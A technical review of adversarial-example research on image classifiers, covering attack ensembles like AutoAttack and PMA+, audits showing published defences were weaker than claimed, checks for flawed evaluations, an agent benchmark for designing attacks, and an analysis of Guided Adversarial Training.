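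Under ℓ∞, targeted APGD came first on both datasets, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. Untargeted APGD was almost level on CIFAR-10 at 97.5%, but scored 97.0% on ImageNet, which has many more classes to choose from. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size, which supports the idea behind APGD. This ranking came out before PMA. It also measures something slightly different from the comparison by Xie and colleagues, because an attack can be excellent at 8/255 and less good at finding the smallest possible change.

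The score depends on which attacks are in the pool. A score of 100% would mean that no other tested attack found a smaller change, but smaller changes might still exist.

AttackBench also showed that the software can matter more than the choice of attack. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, APGD scored 97% in one library and 39.1% in its original code. Cinà and colleagues point out that the library used the DLR loss by default, while the original used cross-entropy. The loss is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since cross-entropy was at least as strong as DLR on eight of the eleven ImageNet networks when Xie and colleagues ran both inside APGD. In another case, under a different distance, APGD's score fell from 90.9% to about 26% because one library's default of five restarts used up its queries. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) therefore advise practitioners to check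 an implementation before trusting its results.

### Which ensemble to use

No single attack reached the best possible score in AttackBench, so combining attacks still helps. Xie and colleagues paired PMA with each of 16 other attacks and found that targeted APGD added the most. This pair, called PMA+, left accuracy 0.02 to 0.15 points lower than AutoAttack did on all 29 networks. For CIFAR-10, the reported figures seem to use whichever of two losses worked better for each network, but using only the DLR loss would still have beaten AutoAttack on all ten. DLR also helps with overconfident models, on which PMA may fail.

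Even PMA+ misses some adversarial examples. Adding the other 15 attacks brought accuracy to 0.99 points below AutoAttack's figure on one network, though the difference was at most 0.18 points on the other nine. MALT also reportedly beats AutoAttack with a fraction of the computation, but no published result in these comparisons shows either MALT or PMA+ beating the other.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built ensembles of minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools the model instead of the most damaging change within a fixed limit, ε. One run then gives the robust accuracy for every ε. This is useful because model rankings depend on ε. When Scionis and colleagues varied it on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places.

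To build an ensemble, a greedy algorithm repeatedly gives more queries to the attack that would raise optimality most per extra query. Scionis and colleagues chose the allocations on 17 models and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images for each. Under ℓ∞, the 12,000-query version consists of:

- 7,500 queries for a minimum-norm version of APGD, split between cross-entropy and DLR
- 3,500 for PDPGD, another minimum-norm attack
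- 1,000 for a single run of FMN, a third minimum-norm attack

Only 100 of these queries go to a targeted run and 8,700 go to random restarts, which is surprising given how well targeted attacks do at a fixed budget. The pool contains no probability-margin attack, so the algorithm could not have chosen one.

Over the whole curve, this ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 test models. At the standard ℓ∞ budgets, it did so on only five, and AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 0.2 points more on average. AutoAttack also used fewer queries at these budgets, averaging no more than 6,691 per image on any test model, because it stops working on an image once an attack succeeds. The new ensembles have a much clearer advantage under ℓ2, which limits the overall size of the change rather than the largest change to any single pixel value. At the standard ℓ2 budgets, the 12,000-query version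 matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points more on average.

PMA+ is the better choice for a CIFAR-10 test at 8/255, and the minimum-norm ensemble is more useful for comparing models across budgets. Both rely entirely on gradients. Scionis and colleagues warn that their ensemble does not faithfully test defences that obscure gradients, and the same must be true of PMA+, so either one still needs a gradient-free attack alongside it.

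## Which published defences turned out weaker than claimed, and how can an evaluator notice?

Almost every defence that outside researchers have re-tested in a large audit was less robust than its developers reported. The losses ranged from a few points of robust accuracy to all of it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. The original papers often contained warning signs, so an evaluator who recognises them can catch many of these failures without inventing a new attack.

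### What three audits found

The earliest of the three audits, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner), examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model but offered no mathematical proof. Seven of the nine defences relied on gradient masking that followed from their design. The audit's new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, only partly, succeeding on 45% of images. The two defences that held up both used adversarial training.

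Some of the original tests were far too weak. One defence randomly switches off parts of the network, and its developers had tested it with an attack that took a single gradient step. A longer attack that averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step reduced its accuracy to 0%. The random-resizing defence's developers had considered a stronger attack, similar to the one that later broke the defence, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible".

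Developers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed against one particular defence. Almost none of the defences that researchers audited in 2017 had faced such an attack, but the share rose to a third in 2018 and to nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen of these better-tested defences from leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and designed a separate attack for each. All thirteen were weaker than claimed, and the developers of twelve confirmed the results. The table shows six of them, all tested on CIFAR-10.

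| Defence | Budget | Original evaluation | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |

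The last three defences kept some robustness, but their new components don't seem to be the reason. Mixup inference blends each input with other images before classifying it, and the underlying network scored 42.5% without blending. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. The same network with adversarial training alone scored over 40%, so adding ME-Net made it less robust. Tramèr and colleagues think the attack used in ME-Net's training was too weak to find the worst adversarial examples.

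Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks whose output involves no randomness. For 48 of them, it found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. The one exception differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had tested it with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, far more computation than AutoAttack uses. Randomised defences did worse, losing more than 10 points in seven of nine tests.

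These errors changed the rankings as well as the scores. Zhang and Xu's defence had a claimed accuracy of 68.7%, the highest of any CIFAR-10 network in the main comparison at 8/255. AutoAttack reduced it to 36.45%, well below the 44.04% that Mądry and colleagues' much older network scored under the same attack.

The audits give different impressions partly because they sampled differently. Tramèr and colleagues avoided near-duplicate defences, while many of the networks that Croce and Hein tested were variants of adversarial training, which tends to hold up. Croce and Hein also depended on developers to supply models, and several didn't reply or couldn't provide them. None of the samples is random, so we can't use them to estimate what share of all published defences is broken.

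Many claims are also hard to check. Carlini and colleagues collected 211 varied defence papers with public code but could run the code for only 46. Most of the failures came from outdated software libraries or missing instructions, so they are not evidence of whether the defences work.

### An ensemble that needed a longer attack

An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks. It is harder to fool than one network only if a change that fools one member doesn't also fool the others. The ensemble diversity defence therefore trains its members to rank the wrong classes differently. Given a picture of a cat, for example, one member might rank "dog" second while another ranks "truck" second.

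The developers reported 48.4% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual limit. They tried many attacks, but several were very similar to PGD and so were likely to fail together. These attacks took only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget in size.

Together, those ten steps cover exactly ε, which is enough to reach the edge of the budget from the clean image but not from a random start on the opposite side of it. This may explain why, in the original results, an attack starting from the clean image tended to beat PGD, even though random starts usually help.

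The ensemble's score of 30.4% at a budget of 0.02 also looked suspicious because it was higher than the 27.8% for a leading adversarially trained model. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the attacks had stopped too early, so they strengthened PGD in stages.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, as in the original evaluation | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
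| 250 steps, three runs per image | 7% |
| The same, followed by a boundary attack | 5% |
| Boundary attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

More and larger steps accounted for 38 of the 48 points. The remaining images needed a different kind of search. The boundary attack starts from a heavily distorted image that the ensemble already misclassifies and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original image. PGD searches outwards from near the original, so the two attacks tend to get stuck in different places.

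### Error-correcting codes and an impossible result

The error-correcting defence gives each class a binary codeword and trains a separate network to predict each digit. Suppose "cat" is 0110 and "truck" is 1011. Four networks each output a number between 0 and 1, and the defence picks the class whose codeword is closest to their outputs. If one network gets its digit wrong on a picture of a cat, the output might be 1110, which is still closer to "cat" than to "truck", so an attacker has to fool several networks at once.

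The developers reported 57% accuracy at the usual budget and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, half the full colour range. The second result shows that their attack was failing, because a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every pixel of every image the same mid-grey. The model must then give every image the same answer, which is right for only about 10% of them when there are ten equally common classes. The developers instead took the drop in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking.

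Tramèr and colleagues found the cause in the code. Each network's score passed through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The code then took a logarithm, applied softmax, and took another logarithm to compute the attack's loss. This sequence is very sensitive to rounding. When a network is very confident, its sigmoid output can round to exactly 1, just as a softmax probability can. The sigmoid's slope is its output times one minus its output, so the computed slope becomes zero and the attack gets no direction from that network.

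Tramèr and colleagues fixed this by removing the sigmoid and the first logarithm from the calculation and replacing cross-entropy with a logit margin loss, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. An attacker can compute gradients on a simplified copy of a defence, provided the resulting images fool the real one. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starts and kept any successful image found during the attack, which reduced accuracy to below 5%.

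### The same mistake in privacy research

Evaluators have made similar mistakes with other kinds of defence. In a model inversion attack, the attacker tries to reconstruct what a model learned from its private training data. With a face-recognition model, the attacker adjusts the input to an image generator until the model identifies the generated face as a chosen person. Evaluators then use a separate classifier to check whether the face looks like that person. Some defences train the model in ways that make these reconstructions less successful.

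Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, tested whether these defences survive small changes to the standard attack. They kept the trained models and the image generator fixed, changed the attack's loss and raised its learning rate tenfold. The table gives the share of successful reconstructions for four ResNet-152 models trained on the FaceScrub face dataset. The last column uses the most successful of three attacks, the standard one and two adapted versions.

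| Model | Standard attack | Best attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |

All three defences still helped, but some helped much less than they had appeared to in the standard test. Trap-MID's apparent benefit over no defence shrank from 42 points to about 10. The adapted attacks recovered more in 25 of 26 comparisons on this architecture across two face datasets.

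One of the new losses addresses a problem similar to the saturation that weakens ordinary adversarial attacks. With cross-entropy, the gradient for the target person's logit is $p_c - 1$, where $p_c$ is the model's probability for that person. This gradient approaches zero as the model becomes confident, so the attack stops improving the face. The new loss replaces the 1 with about 1.05, which keeps the gradient at about 0.05 or more in size even when the model is very confident.

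Measured privacy also depends on which classifier is used to evaluate the reconstructions. For one adversarially trained model, the standard classifier recognised the right person in 43.0% of the reconstructions, while a second classifier, itself adversarially trained, did so in 90.1% of the same images. Smith and colleagues don't treat either classifier as correct, but with a gap this large, the choice of classifier can make a model look far more private than it may be.

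A 2025 study found the same kind of overestimation in defences for language models once researchers tested them adaptively.

### A fixed suite or a tailored attack?

AutoAttack's main advantage is that evaluators don't have to design or tune anything. Croce and Hein point out that even researchers who try to follow published evaluation guidelines can overestimate their defences. Their own results support this, since AutoAttack, with the same settings throughout, improved on 48 of 49 evaluations that the defences' developers had designed. Using the same suite also makes defences comparable. By 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the RobustBench leaderboard covered more than 120 models, each with an AutoAttack score.

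Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool can evaluate every defence, because for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops that attack without being robust. A defence that isn't robust can pass a fixed suite of attacks, either because its developers tuned it to those attacks or by accident.

The k-winners-take-all defence shows what a fixed suite of attacks, such as AutoAttack, can miss. In each layer, the network keeps only its strongest signals and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to an image alter which signals survive, so the output jumps and the gradient at any point is useless a short distance away. On one such network, AutoAttack reduced a claimed accuracy of 52.4% to 18.5%. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step and reduced a claimed 50% to 0.16%. The two networks may differ, but the tailored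 attack clearly found a weakness that AutoAttack had only partly exposed. With 100 steps, the tailored attack needed about two million gradient calculations per image.

Some defences don't fit a standard attack suite. Asymmetrical adversarial training, for example, can reject an image as suspicious. In one version, an ordinary classifier picks a class and a separate detector for that class decides whether to accept the image, so an attacker has to fool both. The developers' own attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the score of whichever wrong-class detector was highest. But that detector might not match the class the classifier had picked. If the classifier picked "truck", raising the "ship" detector's score wouldn't get the image accepted. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a target class at the start and aimed both stages of the attack at it, which reduced accuracy from 30%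 to 11%.

Tailored attacks aren't always stronger, however. On ME-Net with adversarial training, Croce and Hein report 26.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 32% under the tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues, though again the networks may not be identical. AutoAttack is normally a fixed suite, but it also needed some tailoring here. To handle randomness, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step and left out one of the attacks.

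A tailored attack also depends on the skill and effort of the person designing it. The developers of nearly all thirteen defences had tried adaptive attacks, often by copying one that had broken an earlier defence. A reader can't easily tell a serious attempt from a weak one, and the developers have little incentive to break their own work.

The two positions are closer than they appear, since Croce and Hein present AutoAttack only as a minimum test. A sensible rule is to run AutoAttack on every defence it can handle and treat a poor result as decisive. A good result is fairly reassuring for an ordinary network whose only defence is its training method. A defence that adds randomness, image processing, unusual layers or a detector also needs a tailored attack, preferably by someone who didn't build the defence.

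### Can AI agents design the tailored attacks?

If AI agents could design tailored attacks, the main objection to these attacks, the expert time they require, would mostly disappear. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure how close agents are to doing this. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it can alter the images, within the budget, so that the model's accuracy falls to less than half its accuracy on clean images. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from real research code and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course.

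In March 2025, the best agent on the 51 real defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises but only 6 or 9 of the real defences (the paper gives both figures). These scores are well over a year old and come from much weaker models than today's, so they are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

It is still useful to know where the agents got stuck. The Claude 3.7 agent worked through four stages:

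1. It got 31 of the 51 defences to run on an image and return class probabilities.
2. It could compute a gradient for 22.
3. It produced a working one-step attack for 13.
4. It turned that into a successful multi-step attack for 11.

Most of the agents' failures came before the attack began, often because of messy code. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent never found the right fix, and finding it is the part of the job that most needs an expert.

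The success threshold is also crude, because an agent can "break" a defence without showing that anyone overestimated it. One network in Croce and Hein's audit had 83.11% clean accuracy and a claimed robust accuracy of 41.4%, already less than half of its clean accuracy. A better test of an agent's auditing ability would compare its result with the developers' claim or with the best known attack.

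### Checks an evaluator can run

The checks below mostly test the attack rather than the defence. If an evaluation fails one, the reported accuracy is probably too high, but passing a check rules out only one kind of mistake.

An evaluator can check an attack by **running it for longer**. Doubling the steps or adding restarts should barely change the result. When Tramèr and colleagues doubled the steps and used ten restarts against asymmetrical adversarial training, accuracy fell by about one more point, which is part of why they trusted their figures. But an attack can stop improving long before it has found all the adversarial examples. Against the diverse ensemble, accuracy under PGD levelled off at 10% after 250 steps, although the true accuracy was 0%.

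An evaluator can check an attack by increasing its budget. Accuracy should keep falling as the budget grows and reach zero when the attacker can change the image without limit. This check takes little compute and would have immediately exposed the problem with the error-correcting codes. It can't show that the attack works at the small budgets that matter, because adversarial examples are much easier to find at large ones. Adversarial Interpolation, for example, passed this check despite its imbalanced gradients.

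An evaluator can check a gradient attack by also running an attack that doesn't use the model's gradients. The gradient attack has more information and should do at least as well, so if the gradient-free attack lowers accuracy further, something is wrong with the gradient attack. On the k-winners-take-all network, Square Attack left 20.44% accuracy, while the best gradient attack in AutoAttack left 32.34%. The original results for thermometer encoding contained a similar warning sign. Adversarial examples made for a different network reduced the model's accuracy to 67%, while the attack on the model itself left 80%.

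The failure of a gradient-free attack is only weak evidence that a defence is robust. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, Square Attack alone left 53.10% accuracy, 9 points more than the full AutoAttack. A gradient-free attack can also beat gradient attacks on a defence that is still robust. On MNIST, Square Attack beat every gradient attack in the suite on eight of nine networks, including some with ordinary adversarial training that remained highly robust. For those robust networks, the result shows only that gradient attacks aren't enough for a reliable evaluation.

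Evaluators can spot problems by comparing attacks that should give similar or predictable results. An adaptive attack should usually do much better than one that ignores the defence. For an adversarially trained model with Mixup inference, the developers got almost the same result from both, which suggested that their adaptive attack wasn't really adapted to the defence. A large gap between attacks can also indicate a problem. Against a defence that detects adversarial images, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with the margin loss. Tramèr and colleagues traced this to the developers' version of PGD, which didn't take the sign of the gradient, so its steps became tiny whenever the model was confident. Agreement between attacks is weaker evidence that an evaluation is sound, especially if they are all versions of PGD.

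**Classifying the same image several times** can reveal a simple weakness, though only in randomised defences. One defence on MNIST misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time by chance, so an attacker could submit the same image until the model made a mistake. A defence with stable answers may still have adversarial examples, and the attack needs to average over the randomness to find them.

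While the attack runs, the evaluator should check whether the gradient is often exactly zero, whether the loss is still rising at the last step, and whether the attack found an adversarial image and then moved past it. On the k-winners-take-all network, the loss fluctuated without steadily rising, and PGD seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. A plot of the model's scores near one image showed that they jumped when the image changed by less than 0.1% of the colour range. An attack can still fail when the loss rises smoothly, because it may be moving towards the wrong class.

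An evaluator can check an attack's code by running it on other models. The attack should break an undefended network completely and roughly match published results on a well-studied robust one. Cinà and colleagues found attack libraries that crashed in some situations or mishandled class labels. This check catches such bugs, but a correctly implemented attack can still be the wrong one for a new defence.

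**An evaluator can check an attack by planting an adversarial example.** The evaluator keeps most of the defended network but retrains its last layer to separate two groups. The first contains the original image and randomly altered copies of it, and the second contains a different altered image within the same budget. The modified network then has at least one known adversarial example. If the attack can't find any, its failure on the original defence is very weak evidence that the defence is robust. If it finds one, the attack can work through most of the defence's layers. The real adversarial examples may still be harder to find than the planted one, and the test doesn't check for problems in the original last layer.

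## What does training on guided attacks gain?

Guided Adversarial Training (GAT) trains a model on guided attacks to make it more robust. Each attack takes a single gradient step, so GAT needs much less computation than PGD training or TRADES. In the 2020 tests by Sriramanan and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained with GAT on CIFAR-10 had 47.30% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 43.72% for the best earlier single-step method and 48.75% for TRADES. The guided attack accounts for about 3 points of GAT's accuracy, and it helps only when the training loss is changed to match.

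### One training update, line by line

GAT uses one loss to attack and another to train. Write $D$ for GAMA's relaxation term, the squared distance between the model's outputs on the clean image $x$ and the altered image $\tilde x$. The attack tries to increase $\mathrm{CE}(\tilde x, y) + \lambda D$, and training tries to reduce $\mathrm{CE}(x, y) + \lambda D$. The cross-entropy term looks at the altered image in the attack and at the clean image in training. For each image, an update goes as follows:

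1. Add or subtract α at random from every number in the image. On CIFAR-10, α is half the budget, or 4 colour levels.
2. Compute the gradient of the attack loss at this noisy image, and move every number by the full budget, 8 levels, in the direction of its gradient's sign.
3. Clip every change to the budget, then clip the colours to their valid range.
4. Compute the training loss from the clean image and the attacked one.
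5. Average the training loss over the batch and adjust the network's weights to reduce it.

GAT needs the noise because it takes only one step, and $D$ gives no guidance at the clean image. Sriramanan and colleagues also use the noise to move away from any masked gradients near the clean image.

The step is larger than the noise, so every number moves in the direction of its gradient's sign. If the noise pointed the same way, the change is 4 + 8 = 12 levels, which clipping reduces to 8. If it pointed the other way, the change is −4 + 8 = 4 levels. An older method, R-FGSM, uses the same kind of noise but steps only by the remaining 4 levels of the budget, so its changes in the same two cases are 8 and 0. If half the noise agrees with the gradient, GAT moves each number an average of 6 levels in the useful direction, and R-FGSM moves it 4. On a perfectly linear loss, GAT would get 75% of the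 largest possible increase and R-FGSM 50%.

The weight λ stays fixed for most of the training and then rises. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it is 10 until epoch 85 of 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training images) and 40 afterwards. The increase coincides with a tenfold cut in the learning rate, the factor that scales every update to the network's weights. Sriramanan and colleagues saw the loss on attacked images rise after such cuts in R-FGSM and PGD training, and they raise λ to prevent this. The cut alone would reduce the distance term's effect on each update to a tenth, but quadrupling λ keeps it at four tenths.

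Other networks need different values of λ. It goes from 3 to 60 for the larger WideResNet and from 20 to 140 for the ImageNet-100 network. On CIFAR-10, raising the starting λ made ResNet-18 less accurate on clean images and more robust, up to a value of about 10. Beyond that, robustness levelled off or fell.

### Where the text and the algorithm differ

Implementing the printed algorithm exactly would not reproduce the published method. According to the text, every second update sets λ to zero, for the attack only, so that training alternates between ordinary and guided attacks. The algorithm omits this alternation and keeps λ constant, although the implementation notes describe raising it late in training.

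In the text, Sriramanan and colleagues also say they chose cross-entropy so that the attack and training would use the same loss. Taken literally, this doesn't match the algorithm, because its two cross-entropy terms use different images. They have released their code and trained weights, so a reproduction should start from those.

One reviewer found the alternation "a bit hacky". Without it, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.30% to 46.52%, so most of GAT's robustness doesn't depend on it.

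### Why cross-entropy replaces the margin

GAMA's margin loss works well for generating attacks but very poorly for training. When Sriramanan and colleagues used it for both, the network classified only 23.22% of clean images correctly and 10.98% under AutoAttack, barely above the 10% it would score by giving every image the same answer.

They say only that minimising a margin doesn't suit deep networks. The reason may be that the margin's gradient fades when the model is confidently wrong, which is when training most needs to correct it. Suppose the model gives the true class a probability of 0.01, a wrong class 0.98 and a third class 0.01. Cross-entropy pushes the true class's logit up with a weight of 0.99, but the probability margin does so with a weight of only 0.02. The weak gradient doesn't matter to an attacker, who has already succeeded by then.

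The distance term may have made things worse. A network that always gives all ten classes equal probability has a distance of zero and a margin loss of zero, and perfect classification could lower the margin loss only to −1. The same network has a cross-entropy loss of 2.30 per image, so learning the classes can reduce that loss by much more. Sriramanan and colleagues don't say whether they tried a smaller λ with the margin loss, so a better-tuned version might have failed less badly.

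### How the distance term makes a model more robust

Keeping the clean and attacked outputs close together limits what an attack can do. If the true class leads its strongest rival by a probability of $m$, the attack has to close that gap before the answer changes. The smallest change that does so moves each probability by $m/2$, so the squared distance between the outputs must reach at least $m^2/2$. For a clean output of (0.70, 0.21, 0.09), the lead is 0.49 and the squared distance must reach 0.12. If $D$ stayed below 0.12 for every allowed change to the image, no adversarial example could exist for that image.

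Training can't check every allowed change, so it reduces $D$ only at the one image that the attack finds. Reducing $D$ also makes the next attack better. A one-step attack relies on the loss being almost linear across the budget, which is closer to true when the model's output changes little and smoothly.

A network trained on FGSM examples with no such term scored 96.94% on FGSM images, higher than its 92.89% on clean ones, but 0% under 20-step PGD. It had learned to make the one-step attack ineffective. GAT's network scored 57.37% under FGSM and 53.13% under 20-step PGD. A reviewer of the paper by Sriramanan and colleagues suspected that a smoother loss made FGSM almost as effective as PGD, and these close scores fit that suspicion.

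Sriramanan and colleagues give a more formal argument using the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the image that caused it. They claim that this constant is smaller than

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon'} \, \sup_{\tilde x} \|p(x) - p(\tilde x)\|_2 ,$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the image and $\varepsilon'$ is a distance within which the model's answer never changes. The $\sqrt d$ seems to be a mistake. An adversarial image may differ from the original in a single value, and its total distance is then only slightly more than $\varepsilon'$, not $\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon'$. Without the $\sqrt d$, the bound for a CIFAR-10 image is about 55 times looser. It still shows that smaller output differences mean a smoother model, but it concerns the worst altered image, and training only ever uses the one that a single step produced.

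### How close is GAT to TRADES?

GAT's training loss is the TRADES loss with a different penalty on the gap between the clean and attacked outputs. TRADES measures that gap with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i p_i(x) \log \left(p_i(x)/p_i(\tilde x)\right)$, while GAT uses the squared distance.

The KL divergence that TRADES uses as a penalty is larger when an attack moves probability to a class that the model had almost ruled out, while the squared distance depends only on the size of the changes. Suppose the clean output is (0.70, 0.29, 0.01) and an attack moves 0.05 away from the true class. The squared distance is 0.005 whichever class gains it. The KL divergence is 0.006 if the second class gains it and 0.034 if the third does, because the third class's probability rises sixfold. The KL divergence also has no upper limit, while the squared distance can't exceed 2.

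The bigger difference is in the attack. TRADES takes ten steps to increase the KL divergence alone, without using the label, whereas GAT takes one step and uses the label through cross-entropy. GAT is best understood as a single-step relative of TRADES that uses the label to make up for the missing steps.

Penalising squared output distances in single-step training wasn't new either. A 2019 method called R-MGM did this with the logits of two attacked versions of each image, one made by FGSM and one by R-FGSM. GAT compares the outputs for the attacked image and the clean one, which takes less computation.

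### The results in 2020

All the networks below are ResNet-18s trained and tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Wong and colleagues' method is the single-step training that did very badly on MNIST in the tests of GAMA.

| Training method | Attack steps | Clean | PGD, 500 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-FGSM | one | 89.24% | 34.17% | 33.16% |
| Wong and colleagues | one | 82.83% | 46.03% | 43.12% |
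| R-MGM | one | 82.29% | 45.79% | 43.72% |
| GAT | one | 80.49% | 53.08% | 47.30% |
| PGD training | several | 82.67% | 46.96% | 44.57% |
| TRADES | several | 81.73% | 52.16% | 48.75% |

Under AutoAttack, GAT scored 4.2 points higher than Wong and colleagues' method and 2.7 points higher than PGD training, but 1.5 points lower than TRADES. It was the least accurate of the six methods on clean images.

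The lead over PGD training is less certain than it looks. *Towards Efficient and Effective Adversarial Training* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Rice and colleagues showing that robustness can decline if PGD training goes on too long, and that stopping early can improve it enough to put PGD training ahead of TRADES. The 2020 paper states only that the other methods trained "until convergence", so its PGD network may have been trained past its best point.

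On the larger WideResNet-34-10, GAT scored 85.17% on clean images and 50.27% under AutoAttack, where it had scored 3 points lower on ResNet-18. Wong and colleagues' method barely improved with the larger network, going from 43.12% to 43.14%, which Sriramanan and colleagues blame on catastrophic overfitting. TRADES gained more than either method and reached 53.18%, widening its lead over GAT from 1.5 points to 2.9.

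On ImageNet-100, GAT scored 28.92% under AutoAttack, far above Wong and colleagues' method (20.66%) and slightly above R-MGM (27.68%), but below TRADES (31.66%) and PGD training (32.98%). PGD training also beat GAT on clean images. GAT was 5 points more accurate than TRADES on clean images, so its lower AutoAttack score may partly reflect a different balance between accuracy and robustness.

### PGD ranks GAT too high

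GAT looks more robust than TRADES on a ResNet-18 under 500-step PGD, at 53.08% against 52.16%, but TRADES is ahead under AutoAttack. The same reversal happens on other datasets. The table gives GAT's lead over each multi-step method in percentage points, which is negative where GAT is behind.

| Comparison | PGD, 500 steps | GAMA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, PGD training | +6.12 | +2.82 | +2.73 |
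| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, TRADES | +0.92 | −1.19 | −1.45 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, TRADES | −0.46 | −2.53 | −2.91 |
| ImageNet-100, PGD training | +0.90 | −2.94 | −4.06 |
| ImageNet-100, TRADES | +0.22 | −2.14 | −2.74 |
| MNIST, PGD training | +0.46 | +0.16 | −1.19 |
| MNIST, TRADES | +1.04 | +0.22 | −1.57 |

GAT does better under PGD than under AutoAttack in all seven comparisons, and in five of them the winner changes with the attack. On ImageNet-100, someone testing only with PGD would have concluded that one-step training beats training that takes ten times as much work. Sriramanan and colleagues call GAT's robustness on ImageNet-100 and MNIST comparable to that of the multi-step methods, which is fair under PGD but generous for ImageNet-100 under AutoAttack.

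GAMA gives the right order on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 but the wrong one on MNIST. There, GAT's network kept 92.96% accuracy under GAMA but only 91.03% under the gradient-free Square Attack, a gap of 1.93 points. The gap was 0.81 points for PGD training and 0.14 for TRADES, so on MNIST GAT seems to make a network's weaknesses harder for gradient attacks to find than the other two methods do.

The distance term may explain why PGD overestimates the robustness of GAT models. An attack that changes the answer must produce a distance of at least $m^2/2$, so training can reduce the penalty by shrinking the lead $m$, which makes the model less confident. With a lead of 0.05, the distance can be as small as 0.00125. A less confident model gives the wrong classes similar probabilities, which spreads PGD's cross-entropy gradient across all of them. In Ma and colleagues' tests, label smoothing raised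 accuracy under PGD in much the same way without making models more robust.

The numbers are consistent with this explanation. When the attack used for testing changes from 500-step PGD to AutoAttack, the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 falls by 5.8 points with GAT, 3.4 with TRADES and 2.4 with PGD training. The drops on ImageNet-100 are 8.5, 5.6 and 3.6 points. On both datasets, GAT and TRADES, which penalise output differences, lose more than PGD training, which doesn't. Nobody has tested the explanation directly, which would require comparing how confident the networks are.

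### The repeat runs

A reviewer asked whether GAT gives similar results from different random starts, since Wong and colleagues' method sometimes collapses. Sriramanan and colleagues trained the ResNet-18 six times and tested each network with 100-step PGD, but published two different sets of results.

| Version of the paper | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 51.70% | 51.99% | 52.35% |
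| Conference supplement | 52.46% | 53.03% | 53.26% |

The headline figure of 53.08% is typical of the runs that Sriramanan and colleagues listed with the final conference paper, one of which scored exactly 53.08%. It is higher than all six runs in the preprint, so judged by those alone, the published network would be an unusually lucky one.

The preprint probably kept an outdated list. Its GAT ablation and ImageNet-100 results match those in the conference version. The training evidently changed after submission, since one reviewer had complained that the WideResNet scored only about 80% on clean images and the published figure is 85.17%.

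In each list, the method is stable at the standard budget, with less than one point between the best and worst runs and no collapse. Neither list includes results under AutoAttack, which matter more, so how much those vary between runs is unknown.

### Which part of GAT does the work?

GAT changes both the attack and the training loss. Sriramanan and colleagues trained networks with each change alone, which helps separate their effects. "Plain" training here means minimising cross-entropy on both the clean and the attacked image.

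| Attack during training | Training loss | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | plain | 89.24% | 34.23% | 33.16% |
| Guided | plain | 90.21% | 33.57% | 32.29% |
| Ordinary | with distance term | 80.05% | 51.80% | 44.21% |
| Guided in every update | with distance term | 80.22% | 51.50% | 46.52% |
| Guided in alternate updates (GAT) | with distance term | 80.49% | 53.08% | 47.30% |

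Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rises by 14.1 points from the first row to the last. The new training loss accounts for 11.1 of those points without any guided attack. Using the guided attack without the new loss makes the network slightly worse. With the distance term in the loss, switching to guided attacks adds another 3.1 points.

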